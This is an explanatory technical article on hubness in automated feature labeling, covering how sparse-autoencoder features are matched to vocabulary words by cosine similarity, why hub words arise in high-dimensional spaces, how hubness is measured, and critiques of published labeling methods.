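# Hubs and False Concept Matches in Automated Feature Labeling

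## How features are matched to concepts, and what a hub is

Automated feature labeling assigns a word or short phrase to each of a neural network's features, the internal quantities that rise and fall with its input. A large network has thousands or millions of features, too many to inspect by hand. Many labeling programs represent the features and a list of candidate words as vectors in the same space, then give each feature the word whose vector is closest. In spaces with many dimensions, a few vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbor of very many others. A word whose vector is a hub can therefore become the label of features that have nothing to do with it, which is a known weakness of this method.

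### Features, embeddings and cosine similarity

At each layer, a neural network converts its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one position in such a list. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name, so researchers also look for directions in the space of activations. Each direction is a weighted combination of many neurons. A feature is either a neuron or a learned direction that someone wants to name.

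A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Given an activation vector a, its encoder computes a strength s for every feature, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up

a ≈ s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₕpₕ

where p₁, the decoder vector of feature 1, is the direction that feature 1 adds to the rebuilt activation, and so on for all h features. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained SAEs of this kind on an image model. They minimized the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Words play no part in this training, so the features come out with numbers and no names. As Rao and colleagues point out, sparsity doesn't guarantee that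 a given feature matches anything a person would recognize.

To label features with words, a program must represent the words as vectors. An embedding is the vector a model assigns to an input such as a word, sentence or picture, and training places inputs with related meanings near one another. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has separate encoders for images and text that produce vectors in the same space. Software can therefore compare a photograph directly with a caption, or a direction found in CLIP's image vectors with an English word.

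The usual yardstick is cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cosines between images and texts tend to be low. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reported that cosines between two images, or between two captions, clustered at positive values, while cosines between an image and a caption were closer to zero. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) scored human-written captions against the photographs they describe, using a measure that multiplies the cosine by 2.5. The average for one widely used CLIP model was 0.759, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. A good match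 can therefore have a low score, and labeling programs rely more on the order of the candidates than on the size of the top score.

### Three matching tasks

A program can match features with concepts in three ways. It can take a feature's vector and find the nearest word. Rao and colleagues did this when they gave each decoder vector the word with the highest cosine similarity among 20,000 frequent English words. It can also collect the inputs that activate a feature and find the concept that fits them best. CLIP-Dissect, which Rao and colleagues used as their baseline, names neurons this way. Or it can start from a given concept's vector and find the nearest feature. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) includes this comparison for the SAE features of an image model.

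The program chooses concepts from a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of words or phrases that varies considerably between papers. The list in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, drawn from captions, with near-duplicates (pairs with a cosine above .9) removed. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses 98,619 words and names a feature by the words that activate it most strongly. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes nearest-word naming from an earlier paper and applies it to a different kind of SAE, but concedes that tying concepts to specific neurons "remains non-trivial".

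Each case has a set of queries and a set of candidates. For each query, the program ranks the candidates and keeps the top of the ranking. Hubs are a property of all the rankings together, so a single ranking can't reveal them.

### Counting neighbors

The k-occurrence of a candidate x, written Nₖ(x), is the number of queries that have x among their k nearest candidates. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defined it for a single set of points that serve as both queries and candidates. *NeighborRetr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same count to retrieval between texts and images or videos, where the queries form a separate set. This second version suits matching between features and words.

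A hub is a point whose k-occurrence is far above the average, and an antihub is a point that appears on few lists or none. The threshold for a hub varies by source. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) sets it at 100 lists or more, with k = 10. The default in scikit-hubness, according to its *Hubness analysis* documentation, is more than 2k, which would be at least 21 lists for the same k. Lin and colleagues count a point as a "bad hub" if it appears more than 16 times and as an antihub if it appears fewer than 4 times. By those limits, CLIP's rankings on a benchmark of images and captions contained 937 antihubs and 106 bad hubs among 1,332 items. The rate of correct first hits was 9.8% for the bad hubs and 35.7% for the items between the two limits.

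The baseline for these counts is k. If nearness were always mutual, with x on y's list whenever y is on x's, each point would appear on the lists of exactly the k points on its own list, so every k-occurrence would equal k. Data in a few dimensions come fairly close to this. With 10,000 random points in three dimensions, Radovanović and colleagues found counts scattered around k much as they would be if the links were random. A hub's links can't all be mutual. If a point is among the ten nearest neighbors of a hundred others, at least ninety of those can't be among its own ten, as Nielsen and Hansen (2023) observe in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*.

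Hubs and antihubs also occur together, because the number of places in the candidate lists is fixed. If n queries each list k of m candidates, there are nk places, an average of nk/m per candidate. That average equals k when queries and candidates are the same set. Every place a hub takes above the average leaves one fewer for the other candidates. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, report that in data with class labels, hubs can spread their labels too widely and the information that antihubs carry is lost. In feature labeling, a hub word would be matched to many features, and an antihub word would rarely be matched to any, even if the network had a good feature for it.

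When features are matched to words, a word's count should be compared with the average count, nk/m, instead of k. This average can be far from 1 even when each feature gets a single label. A dictionary of 8,000 features can then use at most 8,000 words of a 20,000-word vocabulary, so at least 60% of the words will have a count of zero even if there are no hubs. With 100,000 features and the same vocabulary, the average is five features per word.

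### Five features and four words

To illustrate the counts, the table below gives invented cosine similarities between five features, f1 to f5, and a vocabulary of four words. The last column stipulates what each feature really represents.

| Feature | zebra | sunglasses | fog | graphics | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | .30 | .10 | .12 | .31 | zebra |
| f2 | .11 | .29 | .10 | .32 | sunglasses |
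| f3 | .12 | .11 | .28 | .30 | fog |
| f4 | .10 | .12 | .11 | .36 | graphics |
| f5 | .11 | .11 | .10 | .37 | graphics |

Choosing the highest score in each row labels all five features "graphics", and three of those labels are wrong. With k = 1, "graphics" has a k-occurrence of 5, compared with an average of 1.25, and the other three words are antihubs with counts of 0.

In all three errors, the correct word comes second to "graphics", by .01 for f1, .03 for f2 and .02 for f3, and scores well above the other two words. "Graphics" ranks first because its score never drops below .30, while every other word scores between .10 and .12 on features it doesn't apply to. The relation is also one-sided, since "graphics" is the nearest word to f1 but f5 is the nearest feature to "graphics".

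Some texts do behave like the last column in real CLIP models. Deguchi and colleagues searched for a single text with a high average similarity to as many photographs as possible, and found a string of gibberish that begins "today color photo". Its average score on the MSCOCO test photographs was 0.842, a cosine of about .34, compared with 0.759 for the captions people had written for those photographs. Adding the string to the pool of captions reduced the share of photographs with a correct first hit from 50.5% to 44.2%, so the gibberish had become the nearest text for at least 6.3% of the photographs. This hub was deliberately optimized, so an ordinary vocabulary word will probably be less extreme. The experiment shows that such a hub can exist in CLIP's space, but it did not measure how often everyday words are hubs.

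### Measuring hubness with one number

A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 20,000 counts, and researchers condense them into a single figure. The oldest choice is k-skewness, the standardized third moment of the counts:

k-skewness = (1/m) Σ ((Nₖ(x) − μ) / σ)³

The sum runs over all m candidates, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their k-occurrences. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large ones more weight, so a few very high counts raise the value. Counts distributed symmetrically around their mean give 0. For uniformly distributed points and k = 5, Radovanović and colleagues obtained 0.121 in 3 dimensions, 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100. For normally distributed points, they obtained 19.210 in 100 dimensions.

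The Gini coefficient and the Robin Hood index (also known as the Hoover index) come from the study of income inequality, with places on neighbor lists in the role of money. The Gini coefficient compares every candidate with every other:

Gini = Σ Σ |Nₖ(x) − Nₖ(y)| / (2m²μ)

The Robin Hood index is the share of all places that would have to change hands before every candidate had the same number:

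Robin Hood = Σ |Nₖ(x) − μ| / (2mμ)

The Gini coefficient and the Robin Hood index are both 0 when all counts are equal and approach 1 when one candidate out of many takes every place. (Nielsen and Hansen divide by 2k(m − 1), which gives nearly the same value for a large set of points.) When a big hub loses places to a smaller one that is also above the average, the Gini coefficient falls but the Robin Hood index does not change.

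In the example, the counts are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and both indices equal .75, meaning that 3.75 of the five places would have to move. The correct labels would give counts of 1, 1, 1 and 2 and lower both indices to .15. The indices should not reach zero, since two features do represent graphics. However, k-skewness is 1.15 for both the wrong and the correct labels, because it depends only on the shape of the distribution, and one count above three equal counts has the same shape whatever the distance between them. Four candidates can't produce a higher value, so the measure needs a large vocabulary to be informative.

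Even in large collections, the measures can give conflicting results. Nielsen and Hansen applied mutual proximity, one of the corrections for hubs, to embeddings of newsgroup posts. For one model, k-skewness rose from 8.79 to 20.98 while the Robin Hood index fell from .35 to .20. Neighbor relations had become more even for most posts, but a few extreme hubs remained, all of them texts that were empty or held only blank characters. Such outliers affect k-skewness strongly and the Robin Hood index much less. For labels, it seems sensible to report both measures along with a list of the most frequent words, since such a list would have made the blank posts easy to spot.

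No cut-off for hubness is generally accepted. Nielsen and colleagues treat a k-skewness of 3 as high, and the scikit-hubness documentation describes a Robin Hood index of .56 as rather high hubness. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) use lower thresholds in *Are we describing the same sound?*, where they call hubness significant above a skewness of 1.0 and an index of .25. They also compared their 150 terms for piano playing with a random baseline of the same size, which is more useful than choosing a threshold. At k = 8, the baseline had a skewness of 0.37 and an index of .13, while the worst of four text-embedding models had 1.97 and .39.

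Recent image models also show hubness. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) examined 17 combinations of data set and embedding model with k = 5 and found hubness in all of them. In the mildest case, ImageNet photographs in the DINOv2 model, the most popular 1% of images appeared on 4.4 times as many lists as the average image, and 10% of images appeared on none. For the newer DINOv3, the figures on the same photographs were 8.0 times and 20%. By the paper's estimate, the ratio without hubness would be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of images would appear on no list. Sixteen of the combinations matched images to other images, and the remaining one matched music recordings to other recordings. These results make it plausible that there are also hubs among word vectors when the queries are SAE features, but the paper didn't measure that case.

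### Other reasons for a repeated label

A label that recurs across features is a reason to look for a hub, but it doesn't prove there is one, because several features may share a concept. In the table, "graphics" is correct for both f4 and f5. Features can also share a label that is correct but too coarse to distinguish them. Rao and colleagues show two features named for bridges, of which one responds to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges, and two named "tree", of which one responds to Christmas trees and the other to trees in a field.

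The right word may also be missing from the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, the features' labels changed to these more specific terms. When they deleted "bridge", the labels worsened to "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. Deleting "fog" from the invented table would leave f3 with "graphics" at .30 and nothing else above .12. Rescaling the remaining scores could not recover the missing word.

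Some features respond to several unrelated things, so any single word is at best partly right for them. If many of these features are matched to the same broad term, the repetition looks just like the effect of a hub. In a study by Rao and colleagues, human raters found a feature's top images less consistent in meaning when the cosine between the feature and its assigned word was low. A low winning score can therefore indicate that a feature responds to unrelated things or that the vocabulary lacks a suitable word. It is much less useful for detecting hubs, because their scores don't look unusually low.

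The remaining possibility is a nuisance hub. The feature has one clear meaning and the vocabulary contains the word for it, but another word ranks higher because its vector lies close to nearly everything. Nielsen and colleagues use the term for hubs that arise from the geometry of the space alone, with no guarantee of real similarity. "Graphics" is a nuisance hub for f1, f2 and f3, but it is the correct label for f4 and f5. Removing it from the vocabulary would therefore correct three labels and make two wrong. The label for f4 would become "sunglasses", with a score of .12, and f5 would have a tie between "zebra" and "sunglasses".

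## Why hubs form, and when a popular match is correct

Hubs form in high-dimensional spaces because most points are almost equally far from one another, so a point that is slightly closer to the others can rank near the top of many rankings. A word can also top many rankings because it is the right answer to many queries, and the neighbor counts look the same in both cases.

### Distance concentration

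When points have coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance between two points in 3 dimensions averages 2.26, with a standard deviation of 0.95. In 300 dimensions, it averages 24.5, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The average grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions while the standard deviation hardly changes, so the spread falls from 42% of the average to 4%, an effect called distance concentration. When Nielsen and colleagues drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions, none was below 20.

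Concentration makes a point's nearest neighbors almost as far away as the average point. Among 10,000 points in 3 dimensions, the five nearest neighbors of a typical point lie within about 0.2 of it, less than a tenth of the average distance. In 300 dimensions, the fifth nearest neighbor is about 21.7 away, or 89% of the average distance. Every query still has a nearest neighbor, but a little noise can change which point that is.

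### Spatial centrality

Some points lie closer to the mean of the data than others do. For a candidate x and queries q with mean c, the average squared distance has two parts:

average of |x − q|² = |x − c|² + average of |q − c|²

The second part is the same for every candidate, so of two candidates, the one nearer to the mean is nearer to the queries on average. This tendency is called spatial centrality. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) proved that it holds for any data distribution. Spatial centrality also holds in any number of dimensions, so it explains which points become hubs but not why hubs are rare in 3 dimensions.

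Points near the mean are closer to the other points on average, and this advantage grows with dimension. Suppose that in the normal data, point b lies at the average distance from the mean and point a lies two standard deviations closer. The average distance to the other points is then shorter for a than for b, by 0.59 in 3 dimensions and by 0.98 in 300. Radovanović and colleagues proved that this gap grows with the dimension, at least above some starting value, which was very low in their simulations.

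The effect of the gap depends on how close a point must be to a query to get onto its list. In 3 dimensions, the point must be within about 0.2 of the query, and an average advantage of 0.59 isn't enough to bring *a* that close. With k = 5, both points appear on about five lists. In 300 dimensions, a point only has to be about 2.8 closer than average to be among the five nearest of 10,000, and *a*'s position alone provides about a third of that. Under a normal approximation, *a* appears on roughly 40 lists and *b* on fewer than one.

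Salvy and colleagues explain the same effect with the Pythagorean theorem. In high dimensions, the lines from the mean to two random points are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between the points is close to the sum of their squared distances from the mean. A point near the mean has a small term in every such sum. Deleting the most central points doesn't help, because the next most central ones become hubs.

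Simulations support this account. Radovanović and colleagues computed the rank correlation between points' k-occurrence and their distance from the mean, using 10,000 uniformly distributed points. The correlation was −0.02 in 3 dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100.

### Real data and intrinsic dimension

Real data have clusters and columns that depend on one another, which random points lack. Radovanović and colleagues therefore examined 50 public data sets, including measurements from the UCI repository, gene-expression data and texts represented by word counts. With k = 10, the rank correlation between k-skewness and the number of dimensions was 0.62. It rose to 0.80 when they replaced the number of dimensions with the intrinsic dimension, roughly the smallest number of dimensions that can account for the distances between the points. A data set can have thousands of columns and a low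 intrinsic dimension if the columns largely repeat one another.

| Data set | Dimensions | Estimated intrinsic dimension | k-skewness | k-skewness after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (patient survival) | 3 | 2.9 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| Handwritten numerals | 216 | 8.5 | 0.83 | 5.49 |
| Ovarian cancer samples | 15,154 | 9.6 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Movie reviews | 11,885 | 55.0 | 8.80 | 7.25 |

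For the last column, the researchers shuffled the values within each column of the data. Shuffling keeps each column's distribution but destroys the dependencies between columns, which raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of columns. Skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional sets, though not in the movie reviews. Consistent with this, compressing the data with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, left skewness about constant until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained. Shortening the vectors is therefore unlikely to remove hubs unless it also discards information.

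When data has clusters, hubs tend to lie near the cluster centers. For the handwritten numerals, k-occurrence had a rank correlation of −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster's center, but only −0.11 with distance from the overall mean. A concept vocabulary also has clusters, such as animals, places and materials, so it could have several local hubs instead of one hub for the whole vocabulary.

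Radovanović and colleagues called a neighbor relation "bad" if the two points belonged to different classes. Across 50 data sets, the share of bad relations correlated strongly (0.85) with how much classes were mixed within clusters, but had almost no correlation (−0.08) with k-skewness, a measure of hubness. High intrinsic dimension mainly affected how the errors were distributed, since the points with the most bad relations were more often the points with the most relations overall. None of the data sets consisted of neural-network embeddings, so the correlations may differ for labels. They do suggest that a long list of features under one word can contain many errors even if hubness did not create them.

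### Dimension, density or the distance measure

Whether high-dimensional points form hubs depends on how they are distributed. Salvy and colleagues placed 20,000 points uniformly on a sphere in 32 dimensions and found no hubs, but normally distributed points in 32 dimensions had them. No point on a uniformly covered sphere is more central than another. Radovanović and colleagues also describe older proofs that hubs don't arise among points spread evenly through unbounded space or over a torus. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), a study of document search for language models, is therefore too broad in concluding that hubness is a generic consequence of high-dimensional geometry and isn't tied to any particular distribution.

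Salvy and colleagues prefer the explanation Low and colleagues proposed in 2013, that density gradients cause hubs. A point's nearest neighbor tends to lie in the direction in which the data become denser, so points in dense regions often become the nearest neighbors of points in sparser ones. A boundary has the same effect, because density drops to zero beyond it. This explains why uniformly distributed points in a cube have hubs. Radovanović and colleagues proved that if the points continued evenly outside the cube, the nearest neighbor of a point inside would almost certainly lie outside once the dimension was high enough. Because there are no points outside, the nearest neighbor must instead be further in.

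A density gradient can produce hubs only if there are enough dimensions. Hara and colleagues point out that on a line, a point can be the nearest neighbor of at most two others, however steep the gradient. The limit is 5 in two dimensions and 11 in three, and it continues to grow exponentially with dimension. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because high dimension makes large counts possible and an uneven distribution determines whether any point gets them.

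Others blame the distance measure. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that hubs appear in lists of the k nearest neighbors but not when each point is linked to everything within a fixed distance, and asks why this would happen if dimension were the cause. The paper tested a similarity measure based on how often two points fall into the same cell of a random partition of the data. As the dimension grew, hubness stayed low with this measure but increased with a standard kernel based on Euclidean distance. Since the cells adapt to local density, this result also fits the density explanation. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) argues that a different measure can only reduce the problem and that data without boundaries are rare in practice.

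Cosine similarity is the most important case for feature labels. Radovanović and colleagues found that it produced no hubs among normally distributed points with mean zero, because the directions of such points cover the sphere uniformly. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025) also found no dramatic skew with cosine distance in 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions, although they counted how often a search program visited each point, not how many neighbor lists included it. Real embeddings usually point in some directions more than others, and cosine similarity doesn't correct this because it removes only differences in length. Salvy and colleagues found that projecting real embeddings onto a sphere, which makes Euclidean and cosine rankings identical, did not eliminate hubs.

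### The shared mean of the features

When a program matches features to words, the queries and candidates come from different sets. The mean that matters is then the mean of the features. Call it m, and write each feature vector as f = m + r, where r is the remainder that distinguishes this feature from the average one. For a concept vector c,

f · c = m · c + r · c

The first term, m · c, adds the same amount to the concept's score whatever the feature represents. The remainders average to zero, so m · c is the concept's average score over all features. If the program first scales all vectors to length 1, the scores are cosines.

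In *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013) used this relation to explain hubs within a single data set. They proved that a fixed vector's expected inner product with a random data point equals its inner product with the mean of the data. The proof doesn't require the fixed vector to come from the same data, so it also covers words and features.

In the earlier example with five features and four words, "graphics" has an average score of .33, and the other three words have averages between .14 and .15. Subtracting these averages from the scores for f1, the zebra feature, leaves .15 for "zebra" and −.02 for "graphics". So f1 matches "graphics" slightly less than the average feature does, and "graphics" ranks first in the original scores only because its average is higher.

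A bonus is more likely to decide the ranking when the remaining scores vary less. The cosines between a fixed vector and random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is .58 for d = 3 and .058 for d = 300. This shrinking spread is how distance concentration appears in cosine scores. A difference of .05 between two words' bonuses is negligible in 3 dimensions but nearly a full standard deviation in 300.

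A high average score doesn't guarantee that a word is often the top match. Suzuki and colleagues note that a few extreme scores can raise the average while most stay low. But if the differences between two words' scores are distributed symmetrically, the word with the larger bonus scores higher on more than half of the features.

Suzuki and colleagues generated 1,000 vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions, divided equally among ten clusters whose directions all made the same angle with the overall mean. Vectors only slightly more similar to the mean than the others became hubs, and they appeared among the nearest neighbors of vectors from other clusters. On average, only 22.7% of a vector's ten nearest neighbors came from its own cluster, compared with about 10% for a random choice.

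Programs that use Euclidean distance have an additional bias. Since

|f − c|² = |f|² + |c|² − 2 f · c

a concept with a short vector has an advantage for every feature. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) considers queries and candidates drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and different variances. For a given set of queries, a smaller variance among the candidates weakens spatial centrality, because their lengths differ less. Cosine similarity removes the |c|² term but leaves the bonus m · c.

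Subtracting the mean before matching, which a later section covers, removes this bonus but may not remove every hub. *Localized Centering* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) describes a different kind of hubness that arises in large samples and persists after centering. SAE dictionaries often have many thousands of features, so this second kind could matter there. None of these experiments used SAE features, and they don't show how much m · c varies among ordinary vocabulary words.

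### Frequent tokens and junk tokens

Language models provide the clearest evidence that hubs can be correct. A language model predicts the next token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) from the preceding text, called the context. It represents the context as a vector, takes the inner product of that vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the inner products into probabilities. This task resembles feature labeling, with contexts in place of features and tokens in place of words.

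Nielsen and colleagues studied Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3 models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 contexts of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Pile10k (mixed sources). For every context, they listed each model's ten most probable tokens, then identified hubs using their threshold of 100 lists.

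All 15 combinations of model and text collection had a k-skewness above 40, and the highest value was 90.5. Each had around 500 hubs, including at least one token that appeared on more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists. The biggest hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", "in", the comma and the line break. The rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the collection the contexts came from was between 0.63 and 0.79.

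The hubs also changed with the text. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, a token's popularity had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in Pile10k but only 0.25 with its frequency in Bookcorpus. Training made popularity follow frequency much more closely, but it did not create the inequality between tokens. After 512 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia already had a k-skewness of 54.6 on Bookcorpus, and the correlation with frequency was only 0.39. By the end of training, the correlation had risen to 0.72, while k-skewness had barely changed.

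These popular predictions, or hubs, were right more often than the others in every combination, by 5 to 11 percentage points. For example, when Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Common tokens may be easier to predict, so this doesn't mean that popularity itself improves a prediction. Most of the hub predictions were still wrong, but a correction that demoted all hubs would have removed many correct answers.

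Nielsen and colleagues also proved that distance concentration can't be the cause of these hubs. They defined the distance between a context x and a token y as 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. Distances concentrate only if their variance, divided by the square of their mean, goes to zero as the dimension increases. The probabilities of all v tokens add up to 1, so the mean distance is always 1 − 1/v. The variance is the average over contexts of

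(1/v) Σ (p(y|x) − 1/v)²

where the sum runs over all tokens. This measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. It can go to zero only if the model comes to consider all tokens equally likely in every context, which a trained language model doesn't do.

The theorem doesn't rule out hubs with other causes or guarantee that hubs are correct. The conclusion that they are correct rests on the frequencies and accuracies. The theorem also concerns a limit for a vocabulary of fixed size. With 50,000 tokens, the variance can't exceed 1/50,000, and nearly all tokens are at a distance close to 1 from any given context. The ranking is still informative because training makes the model give a few suitable tokens much higher probabilities. Converting similarities into probabilities isn't enough to make a ranking informative. When Nielsen and colleagues did this for pairs of token vectors, the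 probabilities were almost equal and the hubs were mostly junk.

They found nuisance hubs in two comparisons that a researcher might make to study a language model, but that the model doesn't make when it predicts text.

| What is compared | Measure | k-skewness | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts with tokens | Probability | 40.9 to 90.5 | Common words and punctuation |
| Contexts with contexts | Euclidean distance | 3.2 to 43.3 | Passages unrelated to their neighbors |
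| Tokens with tokens | Euclidean distance | 28.1 to 133.8 | Control characters, runs of spaces, word fragments |

In one context comparison, a citation fragment about packing boxes was among the ten nearest neighbors of a passage about a former communication student in Rio. Such mismatches were identified by reading examples, without a systematic rating. For tokens, the hubs' counts had no consistent relation to word frequency.

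k-skewness can't identify nuisance hubs, because the useful predictions in the table had higher values than nearly all of the context comparisons. Scaling the token vectors to length 1, which gives the same rankings as cosine similarity, reduced the number of token hubs from 182 to 2 in OLMo but increased it from 154 to 157 in Llama.

The token comparisons also complicate the theory. Distances between token vectors were concentrated in Pythia and OPT. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama they ranged down to zero, but Euclidean distance produced junk hubs in those models too. Nielsen and colleagues did not establish why. A density gradient is one possible explanation, but they didn't test it.

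### Diagnosing a frequent label

Cosine matching of features and words is more like the comparisons that produced nuisance hubs. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, not to rank words, so the theorem does not rule out nuisance hubs here. Nielsen and colleagues expect them in CLIP because its users compare images and texts by cosine similarity, but they did not test CLIP.

Some labels may still be frequent because they are often correct, just as "the" is a frequent prediction because it is a common word. If an SAE trained on street photographs has dozens of features for cars, a penalty on popular words could replace a correct "car" with a worse label. Researchers should therefore check why a label is frequent before correcting it.

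One check is to compare accuracy for popular and unpopular labels on a sample that people have judged. Published results differ. Hubs were right more often in next-token prediction, but in the CLIP rankings that Lin and colleagues studied, bad hubs were right much less often than items with moderate counts.

Another check is to match the same vocabulary to features from a model trained on different data. A label that is popular because its concept is common should match fewer features where the concept is rare, just as Pythia's hubs shifted with the text. If the label stays popular across unrelated sets of features, geometry is a more likely explanation.

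The bonus m · c helps to find words worth checking, but it doesn't separate the two causes either. If a third of the features represent cars, the average of all the features points partly toward "car", and the word has a high bonus because it correctly describes many of them. In the five-feature example, the two features that represent graphics account for some of the high average of "graphics", but its average over the other three is still .31.

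## Naming a feature by its nearest words

The most direct way to label a feature is to find the word nearest to its vector. This requires no example inputs, and a program can label a whole dictionary in seconds. But the label depends only on which word ranks nearest, so nothing corrects for hubs. For image models, researchers embed the words with CLIP's text encoder, and for language models, they use the tokens the model can output. The studies below don't report how often each word recurs as a label, so the evidence for hubs in this procedure is indirect.

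### Discover-then-Name

Rao and colleagues trained their main SAE on the output of a CLIP image encoder, a vector with 1,024 entries. The training images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and the dictionary had 8,192 features. They then gave each feature the nearest of their 20,000 common words. For a feature with decoder vector p, this is

label(p) = argmax cos(p, T(v))

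where T(v) is the text vector of word v and argmax picks the word with the highest value. Their printed formula has argmin instead, which would pick the least similar word. In the earlier example with five features, argmin would label f1, the zebra feature, "sunglasses". The overview figure calls for the highest cosine, so argmin must be a misprint, although a summary that Rao and colleagues posted in January 2026 still contains it.

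There are two arguments for expecting a feature's decoder vector p to resemble a word. First, CLIP's training raises the cosine between an image and its caption, so if the SAE splits image vectors into separate concepts, each part should point toward the word a caption would use for it. Second, when only one feature is active, the decoder returns a multiple of that feature's p, so naming p is like naming an image that contains only that concept. The second argument depends on the decoder adding nothing else, but many SAEs also add a constant vector, which complicates the comparison with words.

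Rao and colleagues tested the names in a user study. They sorted the features by the cosine between the decoder vector and the assigned word, and drew five at random from each of three bands: the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. As a baseline, they added nine neurons from the same encoder, named by CLIP-Dissect. For each feature or neuron, participants saw twelve images, the four that activated it most in each of three data sets. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a recognizable concept and whether the word described it. The study received 22 responses.

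Ratings for a shared concept fell as the cosine fell, and some features in the bottom band seemed to have no recognizable concept. SAE features did better than neurons on both questions. Rao and colleagues published the ratings only as a plot, without averages for the bands. Each band had five features, so one unusual feature could shift a band's result considerably.

Some features had a clear concept but a poor name, as a hub would produce. Rao and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may have lacked the right word. The study can't distinguish a hub from a missing word because participants judged one feature at a time, and the paper shows pairs of features with the same name but doesn't count how often names repeat. The sample was also too small to reveal repeats. Suppose one word labeled 100 of the 8,192 features, about 244 times the average for a 20,000-word vocabulary, and these features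 were spread evenly over the bands. The 15 sampled features would then have a 17% chance of including at least one of them and a 1.4% chance of including at least two.

A second test used SUNAttributes, scene photographs that people had marked for 102 attributes. Rao and colleagues used these attributes as the vocabulary, which gives an average of 80 features per word before filtering. They removed features that matched their word poorly and merged the rest by name, so that a word counted as active whenever any of its features was. The overlap between predicted and marked attributes, as a share of all attributes in either set, was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP matched the photographs directly to the attribute words. Merging is reasonable when several features represent one attribute, but it also hides hubs. A wrongly named feature makes its word active in the wrong photographs, and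 one can't tell from the overall score which word was responsible.

These features are best known for their use in image classifiers, but a classifier's accuracy doesn't measure whether the features are named correctly. A classifier built on the 8,192 features reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 59.6% for CLIP without extra training. It learns from the strengths of the features and never uses their names, so shuffling the names would not change its accuracy.

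Rao and colleagues ran one experiment that depended on the names. In the Waterbirds data set, the training photographs show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while the test photographs also include the opposite combinations. The researchers trained a classifier that used five features for each type of bird, then sorted the ten features by name. They counted "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" as birds, but not "forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" or "canoeing". Keeping only the bird features raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%. The names seem to have separated birds from backgrounds correctly, but the experiment doesn't show whether the "sparrow" feature responds to sparrows or to small birds in general.

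"Clic" is an odd label for a feature that helps to recognize landbirds. The instructions for the user study show an equally odd label, "specified", for an example feature with no common concept. Neither word is necessarily a hub, since a feature without a clear concept still gets some nearest word. But it would be worth counting how often words like these appear as labels across the whole dictionary.

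### Thresholds and ratio tests

One way to deal with doubtful labels is to keep only the convincing ones. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew (2025) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.42 and a best match that scored at least 2.0 times as high as the runner-up, and allowed each feature only one concept. One SAE in the paper keeps the 32 strongest features for each image and has a dictionary of 6,144 features, eight times the size of its input. Only 216 matches met all the conditions, which left 96.5% of its features without a name.

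The published counts need careful reading because their stated total, "37,445 neurons", is about six times the number of features in this SAE. The percentages in the text, about 10% and 1–3%, match the first column of counts divided by 37,445. The total is therefore probably the number of words in the vocabulary, and the first column probably counts words that matched a feature rather than features that matched a word. If ten words match one feature, they add ten to a count of words but only one to a count of features. Once each feature may have only one concept, the two counts should be equal, so it is reasonable to compare the 216 with 6,144.

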